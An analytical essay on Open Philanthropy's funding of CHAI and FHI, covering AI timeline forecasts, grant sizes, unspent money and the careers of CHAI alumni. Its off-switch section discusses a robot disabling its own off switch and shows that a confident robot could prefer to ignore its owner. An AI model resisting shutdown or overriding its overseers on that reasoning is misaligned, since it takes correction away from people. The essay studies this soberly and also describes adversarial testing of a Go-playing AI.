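Karnofsky gave 10% as a minimum, so 92% is the most favorable figure consistent with his forecast. But even if he had put the chance at 50%, a center would have needed to produce only 1.6 times the benefits of a two-year project. People who favor field-building usually hope for much more than that.

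The 92% consists almost entirely of futures in which transformative AI has still not arrived by 2036, but Karnofsky gave the cause such high priority because it might arrive by then. Among only the futures in which it does, a benefit due in year 5 arrives before AI in about 74%. The first doctoral graduates, due in year 7, arrive in time in about 64%, and a benefit due in year 15 does so in only about 24%.

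A university center was therefore well suited to transformative AI taking more than 20 years to arrive. If it arrived sooner, which was the possibility that made the cause urgent, most of the center's useful work would have to come from its first papers and students. That early work was still reasonable to fund in 2016, but a funder worried mainly about the next 20 years should have cared a lot about how quickly CHAI could hire.

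### Where the model is too simple

Year 15 is the hardest test for a center, because much of the benefit should arrive earlier. Applied to the whole schedule, using the later date wherever the schedule gives a range, the model implies that 95% of the expected benefit arrives in time if AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. This falls to 73% if the chance is 50% within 20 years, and to 33% if it is 50% within five years. In the last case, more than half of the benefit that arrives in time comes from the first five years, which account for only 30% of the total. These results depend on the guessed shares, so the year-15 figures are more relevant for a donor who cares only about legitimacy.

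The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful. In 2016 it would have been odd to think transformative AI was as likely to arrive in 2017 as in 2035. Suppose the yearly chance instead rises steadily from zero. If the chance of transformative AI within 20 years is 10%, a year-15 benefit then has a 94% chance of arriving in time, rather than 92%. If that chance is 50%, the figure is 68% rather than 59%. In the 10% case, among futures in which AI arrives within 20 years, the benefit arrives in time in 42% rather than 24%. The constant-chance model therefore somewhat understates the 2016 grant's chance of paying off in time.

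A more serious problem is that the model treats any benefit that comes after transformative AI arrives as worthless. Karnofsky's definition includes systems that lack many human abilities, and governments and companies might need trained safety researchers most while such systems were spreading. If a benefit that comes after transformative AI keeps 30% of its value, and there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, a year-15 benefit is worth 39% of its full value instead of 13%. It would be worth much less than 39% if the new systems could do all the research themselves.

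Research can also be finished before AI arrives and still be too late, because developers need time to test a safety method and build it into their systems. If that takes two years, the same benefit has a 9% chance of arriving in time. The deadline could therefore fall before or after AI arrives, depending on whether the center is producing methods, experts or public credibility.

Donors may also value work differently depending on when AI arrives. If it comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, so each contribution may matter more than it would later, when other funders and universities will probably have joined in. Nobody has measured how much more, but suppose, as an illustration, that work ready before an arrival in the first 15 years is worth three times as much as work for a later arrival. The year-15 benefit then has to be 1.2 times the year-2 benefit in the 10% case, instead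 of 1.07 times, and 2.7 times in the case of 50% within 20 years, instead of 1.6.

Karnofsky once took seriously the argument that safety research should wait, because transformative AI might be built in ways nobody yet understands, and research done decades earlier may not apply to it. He came to give this argument less weight, partly because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, which made current methods more likely to matter, and partly because he found problems that seemed worth solving in any case. The argument still favors training people over producing early technical results, because people can learn new methods. This is a reason to fund a center, but also to expect a slow payoff.

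### The same sum with forecasts from 2026

Forecasts published in 2026 disagree so widely that they support almost opposite conclusions about whether a new center would have time to be useful. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published some of the fastest on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

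The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much slower timelines. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

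The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave a median 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median falls in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two different questions.

The next table applies the constant-chance model to a center that opens in late 2026, using the AI Futures Project's figures for white-collar automation and the experts' estimate of 20% by 2039.

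| Forecast | In time if due in year 2 | Year 5 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% before 2028 | 16% | 1% | Below 0.1% |
| 35% before 2028 | 47% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 20% by 2039 | 97% | 92% | 77% |

The two groups' dates differ partly because they are forecasting different events. The institute's AGI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. An AI that replaces the researchers inside one company would meet the AI Futures Project's first milestone long before it met those conditions. Neither event is quite Karnofsky's transformative AI, since a technology can exist for years before it changes the economy.

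The constant-chance model also fits the fast forecasts badly. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead estimated a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A constant yearly chance that fits his first number would imply 90% by 2035. He had deliberately adjusted the results of the group's own model downward because he thought it was too confident. If the lower yearly chance implied by his estimates for 2030 to 2035 continues, a benefit that arrives in year 15 has an 8% chance of being in time, compared with 2% under the constant-chance model. The near-zero figures in the table are probably too low for the same reason, although such a benefit would still usually come too late.

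Neither forecast deserves complete trust. The fast ones have moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The November forecast moved again, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, although it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large acceleration below 4%.

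Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for METR's estimate, so outsiders cannot check it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter, but he thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was less than 50% likely and worried that some people were overreacting.

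The slow forecast has a different weakness. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, panelists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

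A forecaster can underestimate how soon AI will do software tasks and still be right that it will take decades to beat good professionals in every office job. This record is still a good reason for a donor to move the panel's dates earlier, though it doesn't show how far.

### The bet in 2016 and a new bet now

In 2016, timing was a weak objection to funding CHAI. Using Karnofsky's minimum, the risk of early arrival reduced the value of a benefit in year 15 by 8%. If each renewal had an 80% chance, the risk that the center would lose its funding by then was 36%. Whether the center would change machine learning at all was even more uncertain. A funder with Karnofsky's beliefs could reasonably support a slow institution if it also intended to renew the grant. Forecasts made in 2026 use evidence that nobody had in 2016, so they cannot show that the decision was unreasonable.

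By late 2026 transformative AI had not arrived, so the benefits expected in CHAI's first ten years had time to come before it. The benefits expected in 2031 are less certain to come in time. The probability is 92% under the panel's forecast, but only about 16% using the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range.

A donor founding a similar center now would have to decide how much to trust each forecast. If the donor gives equal weight to the panel and to the AI Futures Project's 35%, a benefit in year 15 has a 39% chance of arriving in time and a benefit in year 2 has a 72% chance, so the later benefit must be about 1.9 times as large to be worth the same. With 80% of the weight on the AI Futures Project's forecast, it must be 3.6 times as large. Both ratios are lower than that forecast alone would give, because nearly all the value of a late benefit comes from the possibility that the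 panel is right.

So a new center could still be a reasonable part of a donor's spending, as a bet on slower progress, but it would be a poor choice for someone confident in the fast forecasts. A two-year project would be risky for that person too, since it has only a 16% chance of finishing in time at the upper end of the range. Mowshowitz argues that a plan needs to work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later. For a foundation, this probably means paying for some work that can finish within months and keeping separate money for institutions.

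Renewing an established center's grant can produce graduates sooner than founding a new center. A student who joins a new center in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032 or 2033, while a renewal can fund students who are only a year from graduating.

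## How the grants were sized and what became of the money

Between 2016 and 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded at least $17.7 million to CHAI and $20.4 million to FHI. The table below combines Open Philanthropy's list of its FHI grants with the CHAI awards recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* and an award for FHI's offices recorded in Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. A center may spend much less than it is awarded.

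| Date | Center | Sum awarded | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch of the center |
| September 2016 | FHI | $115,652 | Not stated | Hiring Piers Millett to work on biosecurity |
| March 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | Not stated | General support, mainly reserves |
| July 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 committed, out of up to £13,428,434 | 3 years | AI risk, biosecurity and research on humanity's long-run future |
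| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | 2 years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| February 2020 | FHI | $939,263 | Not stated | New places for doctoral students |
| May 2020 | FHI | $1,586,224 | Not stated | Hiring for the Research Scholars Programme |
| 2021 | FHI | $3,121,861 | 2 years | Programs for early-career researchers |
| 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Expansion of research and student training |
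| August 2021 | FHI | $30,000 | Not stated | Survey of economists about much faster growth |
| November 2021 | FHI | $400,000 | Not stated | Administration, paid through Effective Ventures |
| December 2022 | FHI and others | $1,835,390 | Not stated | Shared offices in Oxford, paid through Effective Ventures |

The office award is missing from the funder's FHI list, presumably because a charity received it. Counting the whole award would bring FHI's total to $22.3 million, though FHI shared the office with several other organizations. Other grants to outside organizations that worked with either center may be missing for the same reason, so both totals are minimums.

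Open Philanthropy explained the early grants well enough for outsiders to reconstruct its reasoning, but not the later ones. In 2016 and 2017 it published the center's budget and a list of its other funders. For its awards to support students and scholars at FHI, in February 2020 and in 2021, it said that a committee had set the amounts by combining its members' judgments.

### CHAI received less than it could spend

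Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's founding grant averaged $1.1 million a year, which was 56% to 74% of his first-year estimate and 16% of the later one. The grant total is almost exactly $5 million divided by 0.9, so the plan may have been $1 million a year for the center, with a tenth of the whole grant for overhead.

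CHAI did not have to spend the money evenly. If it had followed Russell's plan, with spending rising in equal steps from $1.75 million in the first year to $7 million in the fifth, it would have needed $21.9 million over the five years, and the grant would have run out about two months into the third year. To grow that fast, the center would have needed other funders to pay for most of its spending.

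The other available funding was modest. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, or $150,000 a year. He had also applied for a National Science Foundation grant that would have added $7 million to $10 million over ten years. With that grant, CHAI's three longest grants would have provided roughly $2 million to $2.3 million a year, compared with about $1.3 million without it. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that the center would be spending at least $2 million a year after two years, and it set the size of its own grant without waiting for the National Science Foundation's decision.

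The funder did not say why it limited the grant to $1.1 million a year, but starting below Russell's estimate was reasonable. A new center has to recruit before it can spend, and nobody yet knew how quickly Berkeley would hire. The smaller grant meant Russell could not promise candidates a center of the size he had in mind.

In 2019 Good Ventures recorded a supplement of $100,000 a year. The 2021 renewal averaged $2.4 million a year, a little over twice the founding rate. By then Open Philanthropy had seen how the center used five years of funding, but the renewal was still only about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had thought he could use. The renewal's five-year term ends in 2026, and the funder last changed the amount in April 2024.

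### FHI's earlier money and its reserves

FHI had little money for most of its history. Sandberg records that James Martin's school gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. A private donor added £225,000 to the school's second grant. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on systemic risk in insurance, and private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. By Sandberg's count, 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the school, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors.

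Those sums come to less than £400,000 a year. They seem to leave out academic and project grants, which grew after *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded the institute €2 million for work on decisions under uncertainty. The Oxford Martin School's support ended in 2015, so FHI needed a new main funder at about the time Open Philanthropy started working on AI risk.

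Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was worth £1,620,452. FHI planned to spend about £620,000 of it on new junior staff and put the other £1 million into its unrestricted reserves. This would raise the reserves to £1.327 million, increasing them from about four months of spending to sixteen.

A reserve covers fewer months as a center grows. If FHI had spent the 2018 award at its full rate of about £4.5 million a year, its £1.327 million reserve would have covered only three and a half months. A sixteen-month reserve would have required £5.9 million. FHI needed a reserve less while the three-year award paid the salaries, but it would have needed one when the award ended. A donor who pays for a rapid expansion should therefore ask how large the reserve will be at the end of the grant, when the center has the most salaries to cover.

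### What worried the funder in 2017

Open Philanthropy published several reservations about FHI with the 2017 grant. Junior researchers seemed to get little attention from anyone senior, and might have chosen better projects with better guidance. FHI also had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy, and limited knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology.

Of Open Philanthropy's reservations, the one about Bostrom mattered most for the size of a grant. Much of FHI's most valuable work seemed to be his, his own work was already funded, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance. The impact of more money might therefore "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the budget would produce much less than double the benefit. Open Philanthropy added that Bostrom's choice to divide his attention this way did not necessarily seem unreasonable.

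It did not quantify the effect, but a simple formula shows how large it could be. Suppose impact is proportional to spending raised to a power *a*, where *a* is less than 1. Adding £4.5 million a year to an annual budget of £1 million makes spending 5.5 times as large. If *a* is 0.5, impact becomes 5.5^0.5, or about 2.3 times as large, and the average added pound has 30% as much impact as the average pound of the original budget. If *a* is 0.3, impact becomes 1.7 times as large, and the average added pound has 15% as much.

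Expanding FHI could still have been a good use of money, even with strongly diminishing returns. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparable group working on AI strategy, so it had to weigh lower returns at FHI against whatever else it could find to fund. But the maximum it offered in 2018 was about eight times the 2017 grant, which is surprising for a funder that expected returns to diminish so strongly.

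The 2018 award is less surprising given its purposes. Its largest parts were for a training program led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Allan Dafoe had arrived in 2017 to set up the governance team. If these people could supervise junior researchers, using the new money would depend much less on Bostrom's time. Open Philanthropy did not present the award this way, but this explanation is the most natural answer to its concern.

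The published reservations were about what FHI's researchers would do once hired. None was about Oxford, whose permission to hire them was taken for granted. Beckstead may have had doubts that he did not publish, since FHI staff reviewed the text beforehand and a funder has good reasons not to criticize a university it is about to pay. Open Philanthropy tied part of the 2018 award to hiring, which suggests that it saw hiring as uncertain, but this condition would also make sense if its only worry was a shortage of good candidates.

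Open Philanthropy also listed questions to ask later, including whom FHI had hired, whether it had won other grants and whether the reserves had been useful. Open Philanthropy did not answer them in its short explanation of the 2018 award.

### £13.3 million, £6 million and $12.25 million

Oxford and Open Philanthropy published different figures for the 2018 award, partly because the award changed. In October 2018 Oxford announced a donation of up to £13.3 million, the largest in the history of its philosophy faculty. The university said that £6 million was committed up front and the rest depended on hiring.

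Good Ventures has an earlier version of the grant record, last updated in September 2019, which gives a maximum of £13,328,434 and so matches Oxford's figure when rounded. Open Philanthropy changed the amount again in December 2020 and January 2021, and its later maximum is exactly £100,000 higher.

The committed amount is the money that Open Philanthropy had definitely promised by each date. Open Philanthropy reports it in dollars, so comparing it with the maximum, which is in pounds, requires an exchange rate. Its other conversions for FHI used rates between $1.22 and $1.30 to the pound, and the last column of the table uses that range.

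| Date | Maximum | Committed | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | £13.3 million | £6 million | 45% |
| September 2019 | £13,328,434 | $12,066,810 | About 70% to 74% |
| January 2021 | £13,428,434 | $12,250,810 | About 70% to 75% |

Over the first year or so, the committed amount rose by more than £3 million, so FHI was apparently meeting the hiring conditions. During the next sixteen months it rose by only $184,000, and some of that probably came from the increase in the maximum. The faculty's hiring freeze, which began in 2020, is an obvious possible cause of the slowdown. The pandemic might also have slowed recruitment, and Open Philanthropy was by then supporting students and scholars through separate grants.

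If the range of exchange rates is right, between £3.4 million and £4 million of the award was still uncommitted after the last recorded change. The conditions protected Open Philanthropy, which could use that money elsewhere, but FHI lost the staff the money would have paid for.

### The unspent money

Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and its later freeze for the unspent part of the 2018 award, but he does not say how large that part was. He might mean the £3.4 million to £4 million that the funder had not committed, money that Oxford had received but FHI could not use, or both. There appears to be no public account of how much was left, or of whether Oxford returned it, kept it for other work or let departing teams take it.

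The size of the award made some underspending likely even without a dispute. In the earlier example of a £550,000 donation, a researcher cost about £92,000 a year including overhead. At that rate, FHI would have needed about 49 extra people from the first day to spend £13.4 million in three years, and its entire staff peaked at around 40. The award also covered things other than salaries, including full funding for up to eight graduate students, so 49 is only a rough guide.

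The faculty had its own reasons to find an award like this hard to handle, since the maximum was about half of the research income the whole faculty reported for its national assessment period. In a larger department, an institute would have taken up a smaller share of the administrators' work. The journalist Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it.

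Later grants may have met the same obstacle. Ough reports that the freeze of late 2020 covered new research scholars as well as staff. In 2021, Open Philanthropy still recommended another $3.1 million for FHI's early-career programs, paid through the university. FHI could have used some of it to keep existing scholars, but it probably could not have recruited new ones while the freeze lasted, so this award is also a poor guide to what FHI spent.

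A university can also be unable to accept a grant. During the first wave of COVID-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and wanted to expand it worldwide to warn of a possible second wave. Ough writes that a philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept a grant meant partly for outside software engineers. The expansion did not happen, and a list of grants would not show the offer.

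### Is long funding worth more than large funding?

Sandberg concludes from FHI's history that long-term funding and less topic-restricted funding are more valuable than "big funding". The figures mostly support him, at least for a center whose university hires slowly. However, researchers have an interest in saying this, since almost everyone prefers a secure grant with few conditions, and he was writing after FHI had failed to use much of its largest award.

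The next table compares spending the maximum 2018 award over three years with spending it over ten. It assumes that all the money pays for new researchers at £92,000 a year, that the host fills posts at a steady rate, and that nobody leaves. The three-year grant can pay for 49 posts and the ten-year grant for about 15.

| New posts filled per year | Share spent in three years | Share spent in ten years |
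|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 10 | 31% | 93% |
| 20 | 59% | 96% |

If the host filled ten new posts a year, more than two-thirds of the three-year grant would be unspent at the end. Even at twenty a year, it would spend only 59%. A center can spend nearly all of the ten-year grant at any of these hiring rates because it needs far fewer people, and it can offer them longer contracts.

The longer grant would not have protected FHI from a complete hiring freeze by the faculty. Its contracts lasted two or three years, so the staff would shrink no matter how many years of funding remained. Spending slowly also delays the research. That delay mattered little on Open Philanthropy's view of AI timelines in 2016, but it would matter a lot to a donor who now trusts forecasts that AI will advance quickly.

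The Amlin project gives some support to Sandberg's preference for fewer restrictions. It produced a scoring system for systemic risk, and he considers it useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI. By his count, about a fifth of the institute's income therefore went to work that it later handed to another group. By contrast, Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* during years when the Martin School was the main funder, at an average of less than £300,000 a year. FHI's most valued result was written under long-term and fairly modest funding, though a single book is weak evidence about what the next donation will produce.

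Open Philanthropy described the 2018 award as a package with separate parts for training, biosecurity and governance, so it was more restricted than Sandberg suggests when he calls the foundation's funding "generous and unrestricted". In 2020 Open Philanthropy made new grants for doctoral students and research scholars while part of the package was still uncommitted. The simplest explanation is that the remaining money was reserved for other posts. If so, FHI could not easily move it to the programs that could still take people.

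The size of a grant matters most when a center has good candidates and a willing host but cannot pay the salaries. Sandberg says a lack of money held FHI back in its early years. An extra £500,000 a year would have more than doubled its income then. By 2019 or 2020, FHI had the money but was short of permission to use it, which another large grant could do little to change.

### Questions for a new grant

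A donor should know who else will fund a center, and for how long. In 2016, Open Philanthropy knew of no other large funder for CHAI. FHI had several funders in 2017, but by July 2022 it had received more than $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder of similar work.

The donor's share of the budget determines how long a center's reserves will last if the donor leaves. Suppose a center has sixteen months of spending in reserve and its other income continues. If the departing donor paid 80% of the budget, the reserve would last twenty months. If it paid 40%, the reserve would last forty months, which is long enough to find a replacement and recruit under the new grant. A promise to match other donors' gifts could reduce the donor's share over time, but it would be risky for a new center with no other donors yet.

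The donor also needs to know how fast the host university can hire, and the center's director may not be the best person to ask. The university can say how many posts it approved for the center in the last two years and how many months passed between each approval and the researcher's first day. If it filled six posts a year, a budget that assumes twenty is unrealistic. The donor should ask whether the university can pay contractors and other non-academics, since a policy or software project may need them more than it needs another postdoc.

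The grant agreement should specify what happens to unspent money. It can set a date for returning the money, allow an automatic extension if the host causes the delay, and let the team take the remainder to another institution. The donor has much less control once the university has the money, so one solution is to commit the full sum for five years but pay it in yearly installments. Candidates can then count on their salaries, and the donor keeps whatever the center has not yet needed. The donor should also publish the amounts it paid as well as the amount it awarded. Without the payment figures, nobody outside FHI, Oxford and Open Philanthropy can tell how much of the institute's largest grant it used.

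## What CHAI produced in its first ten years

Open Philanthropy published one forecast for CHAI. It gave a 50% chance that by August 2018 the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation. This probably didn't happen, because CHAI was spending too little. CHAI did better at training people, which mattered more to the case for the grant, although several of its best-known graduates were already at Berkeley when the center opened.

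### The forecast for 2018

CHAI's spending is easier to follow than FHI's. Rounded, unaudited figures compiled for donors cover most of the years around the forecast.

| Year | Planned spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Not known | $1.45 million |
| 2019 | About $3 million | $2 million |
| 2020 | $2.15 million | $1.65 million |
| 2021 | Not known | $1.25 million |
| 2022 | $1.75 million | Not known |

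CHAI's spending in 2018 was 28% below the $2 million threshold. It reached the threshold in 2019, a year late, and then fell below it again. Spending was low in 2021 because of the pandemic. The forecast could still count as correct if Open Philanthropy included money that CHAI's professors spent from their own grants, which these figures may leave out.

There appears to be no public record of how Open Philanthropy scored the prediction. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reviews the funder's forecasts as a whole and gives only totals. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, often while investigating a grant renewal. For CHAI, that would have been around the end of 2020. The part of the prediction about reputation depended on an advisor's private opinion,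 so outsiders can't check it.

Readers would have learned little even from a published score. Open Philanthropy measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 50% forecast therefore scores 0.25 either way. Such a forecast is useful only as one of many, to check whether about half of them come true. Prieto found roughly one prediction per $1 million granted, and at that rate CHAI's founding grant would have had five or six. A forecast of how many graduates would be working on AI safety by 2023 would have tested the case for a center much better, but only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about outcomes four or more years away.

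Russell had thought a fully funded center could use about $7 million a year, but CHAI spent less than a third of that in each of these four years. AI Impacts (2017) had warned that slow hiring at CHAI and other new centers would hold back spending across the field. By the end of 2021, CHAI had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for six years at its planned rate of spending. In *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, a December report for the donor group Giving What We Can, Townsend (2021) was unsure whether CHAI was short of money or of skilled people. A shortage of skilled people seems more likely, and Open Philanthropy's decision to start well below $7 million looks right in hindsight.

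### What the money bought: the off-switch game

One of the center's first results concerned a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to do this, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In 2017 the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his advisors, Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, modeled the problem as a simple game between a robot and a person. They showed that a robot is more likely to leave the switch alone if it is uncertain how much its actions are worth to the person.

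Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth either +10 or −10 to its owner. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is good. It has three options:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, the owner allows a good action and switches the robot off before a bad one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

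Waiting is best because the owner knows something the robot does not. A robot that cares only about its owner's interests therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, even if nobody has programmed it to obey.

The advantage shrinks if the robot is more confident or the owner makes mistakes. In the last column of the table, the owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

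| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect owner | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

At 95% confidence, the robot does better by ignoring a fallible owner. If the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should wait only if the owner's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. Ignoring the owner may be acceptable if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that is confidently mistaken about what people want will disable the switch when the owner most needs it.

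The game turned a vague worry into a problem that students could state precisely and then make more realistic, which is much of what a new field needs. The game is harder to apply to current AI because developers do not usually build a language model around an explicit estimate of what its user values. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that such a model will accept being turned off. In *Progress Report*, CHAI's account of its work from May 2022 to May 2023, Russell (2023) acknowledges that nobody designs these models "in the traditional sense" and that the principles on which they work are unknown.

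### Later research

A later project tested existing systems. Adam Gleave, who began his doctorate in 2017, had shown that a program playing a simple game can lose to an opponent that seems to be moving at random. He and his colleagues then trained a program to find weaknesses in an AI that played Go better than any human. The program won with a strategy that a competent human would easily counter. The researchers presented the work in 2023 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and the *Financial Times* reported on a human who had beaten a Go machine. Excellent average performance is therefore not enough to show that a system is safe.

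CHAI's students published 32 papers in the twelve months to April 2023, according to Russell. Many appeared at the main machine-learning conferences, which is some evidence of academic legitimacy, but the count exaggerates how much of the research dealt with the risks that led Open Philanthropy to fund the center. The same report lists a paper on diagnosing hepatitis B and several on the prisoner's dilemma, by researchers with looser ties to CHAI. An academic center attracts people with varied interests, so a donor cannot expect all of them to work on the donor's problem.

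### Where the students went

CHAI's *Our People* page lists 15 former doctoral students. The table groups them by when they began their doctorates and by the workplace listed there.

| Began doctorate | University faculty | AI safety nonprofit | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2015 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Year not given | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 7 |

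The three professors are Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton. All three began their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, so CHAI cannot have attracted them to Berkeley. Students who started in 2016 would normally have applied the previous winter, which was also before CHAI launched. Only five people on the list definitely started late enough to have chosen Berkeley because of CHAI. Of those five, Gleave founded FAR AI, a safety research organization, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Two others work at OpenAI and one at Meta.

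Gleave and Hendrycks were both running organizations within seven years of CHAI's launch, three or four years sooner than assumed in the section on payoff horizons. They left academia to do it. This was good for AI safety research as a whole, but it did less for the plan to establish the topic in university departments.

The list omits Andrea Bajcsy, another graduate Russell names, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and two former CHAI postdocs who are now assistant professors at Oregon State University and the University of Southern California (USC). Six alumni in faculty posts is a respectable number for a small center. But several specialize in robotics, where departments would have hired good researchers anyway, so the appointments are weak evidence that hiring committees had come to value AI safety.

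The USC professor, Erdem Bıyık, had been Sadigh's doctoral student at Stanford before he came to Berkeley as a postdoc. Sadigh, a former CHAI student, had therefore trained a future professor by 2022, about nine years ahead of the schedule. This happened so early only because she had started her doctorate four years before CHAI existed.

CHAI also helped people already at Berkeley move into AI safety. Rohin Shah began a doctorate on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) in 2014 and joined CHAI in his fourth year. He now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and for years wrote a newsletter summarizing new research for the field. Michael Dennis came to CHAI from theoretical computer science. Both are good examples of what Open Philanthropy meant by making the topic easier to take up, though Shah had decided that AI safety was important before he joined.

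Of the seven former students at companies, the page lists only Shah and Sam Toyer, who is at OpenAI, as working on safety teams. With the five at nonprofits, seven of the 15 former students clearly work in AI safety. Including the three professors, whose research covers safe robots and learning what people want, brings the total to ten. Both figures are higher than one would expect from an ordinary computer science department, but students who joined CHAI were already more interested in AI safety than most.

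The center also takes interns, whom Open Philanthropy funds through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* records $500,000 over two years for stipends, software and computing. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, the award had grown to $1.05 million by May 2025. With this award, Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI comes to at least $18.8 million. If we guess that each internship cost $15,000, the larger sum would pay for 35 interns a year. Some interns went on to longer jobs. Steven Wang, for example, interned with Hadfield-Menell and was a research engineer at CHAI from 2018 to 2021.

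### Professors who took jobs at AI companies

Some of CHAI's senior people have also taken jobs elsewhere. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, during the center's first year, and in 2024 Amazon hired him along with other founders of his robotics company, Covariant. By then Dragan was leading work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Tom Griffiths, another founding member, moved to Princeton. CHAI still lists all three as faculty, but they have less time for students at Berkeley.

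A center can train far fewer researchers when a professor stops taking students. A professor with eight doctoral students, each taking five and a half years, produces about three graduates every two years. If that professor takes no new students for four years, the center loses about six graduates, and some of the remaining students need a new supervisor.

Dragan's move probably counts in the center's favor overall, because she can influence how one of the leading developers tests and trains its models. A donor who thinks transformative AI is near should value that more than six graduates who would finish in the 2030s. For a donor whose main aim is to establish AI safety in universities, her move is a loss. Abbeel's move to Amazon is harder to count in the center's favor for either donor, since his main field is robotics and nothing about the job suggests it was mainly about safety.

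It is also possible that the center mostly trains talented people for the companies building the technology it warns about. Seven of the 15 former students went to companies, and most of the seven were not clearly in safety jobs. The objection has some force, but a Berkeley graduate in machine learning could easily have joined an AI company without CHAI, and the center made it more likely that such a graduate already knew about the risks.

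### The book, the workshops and policy

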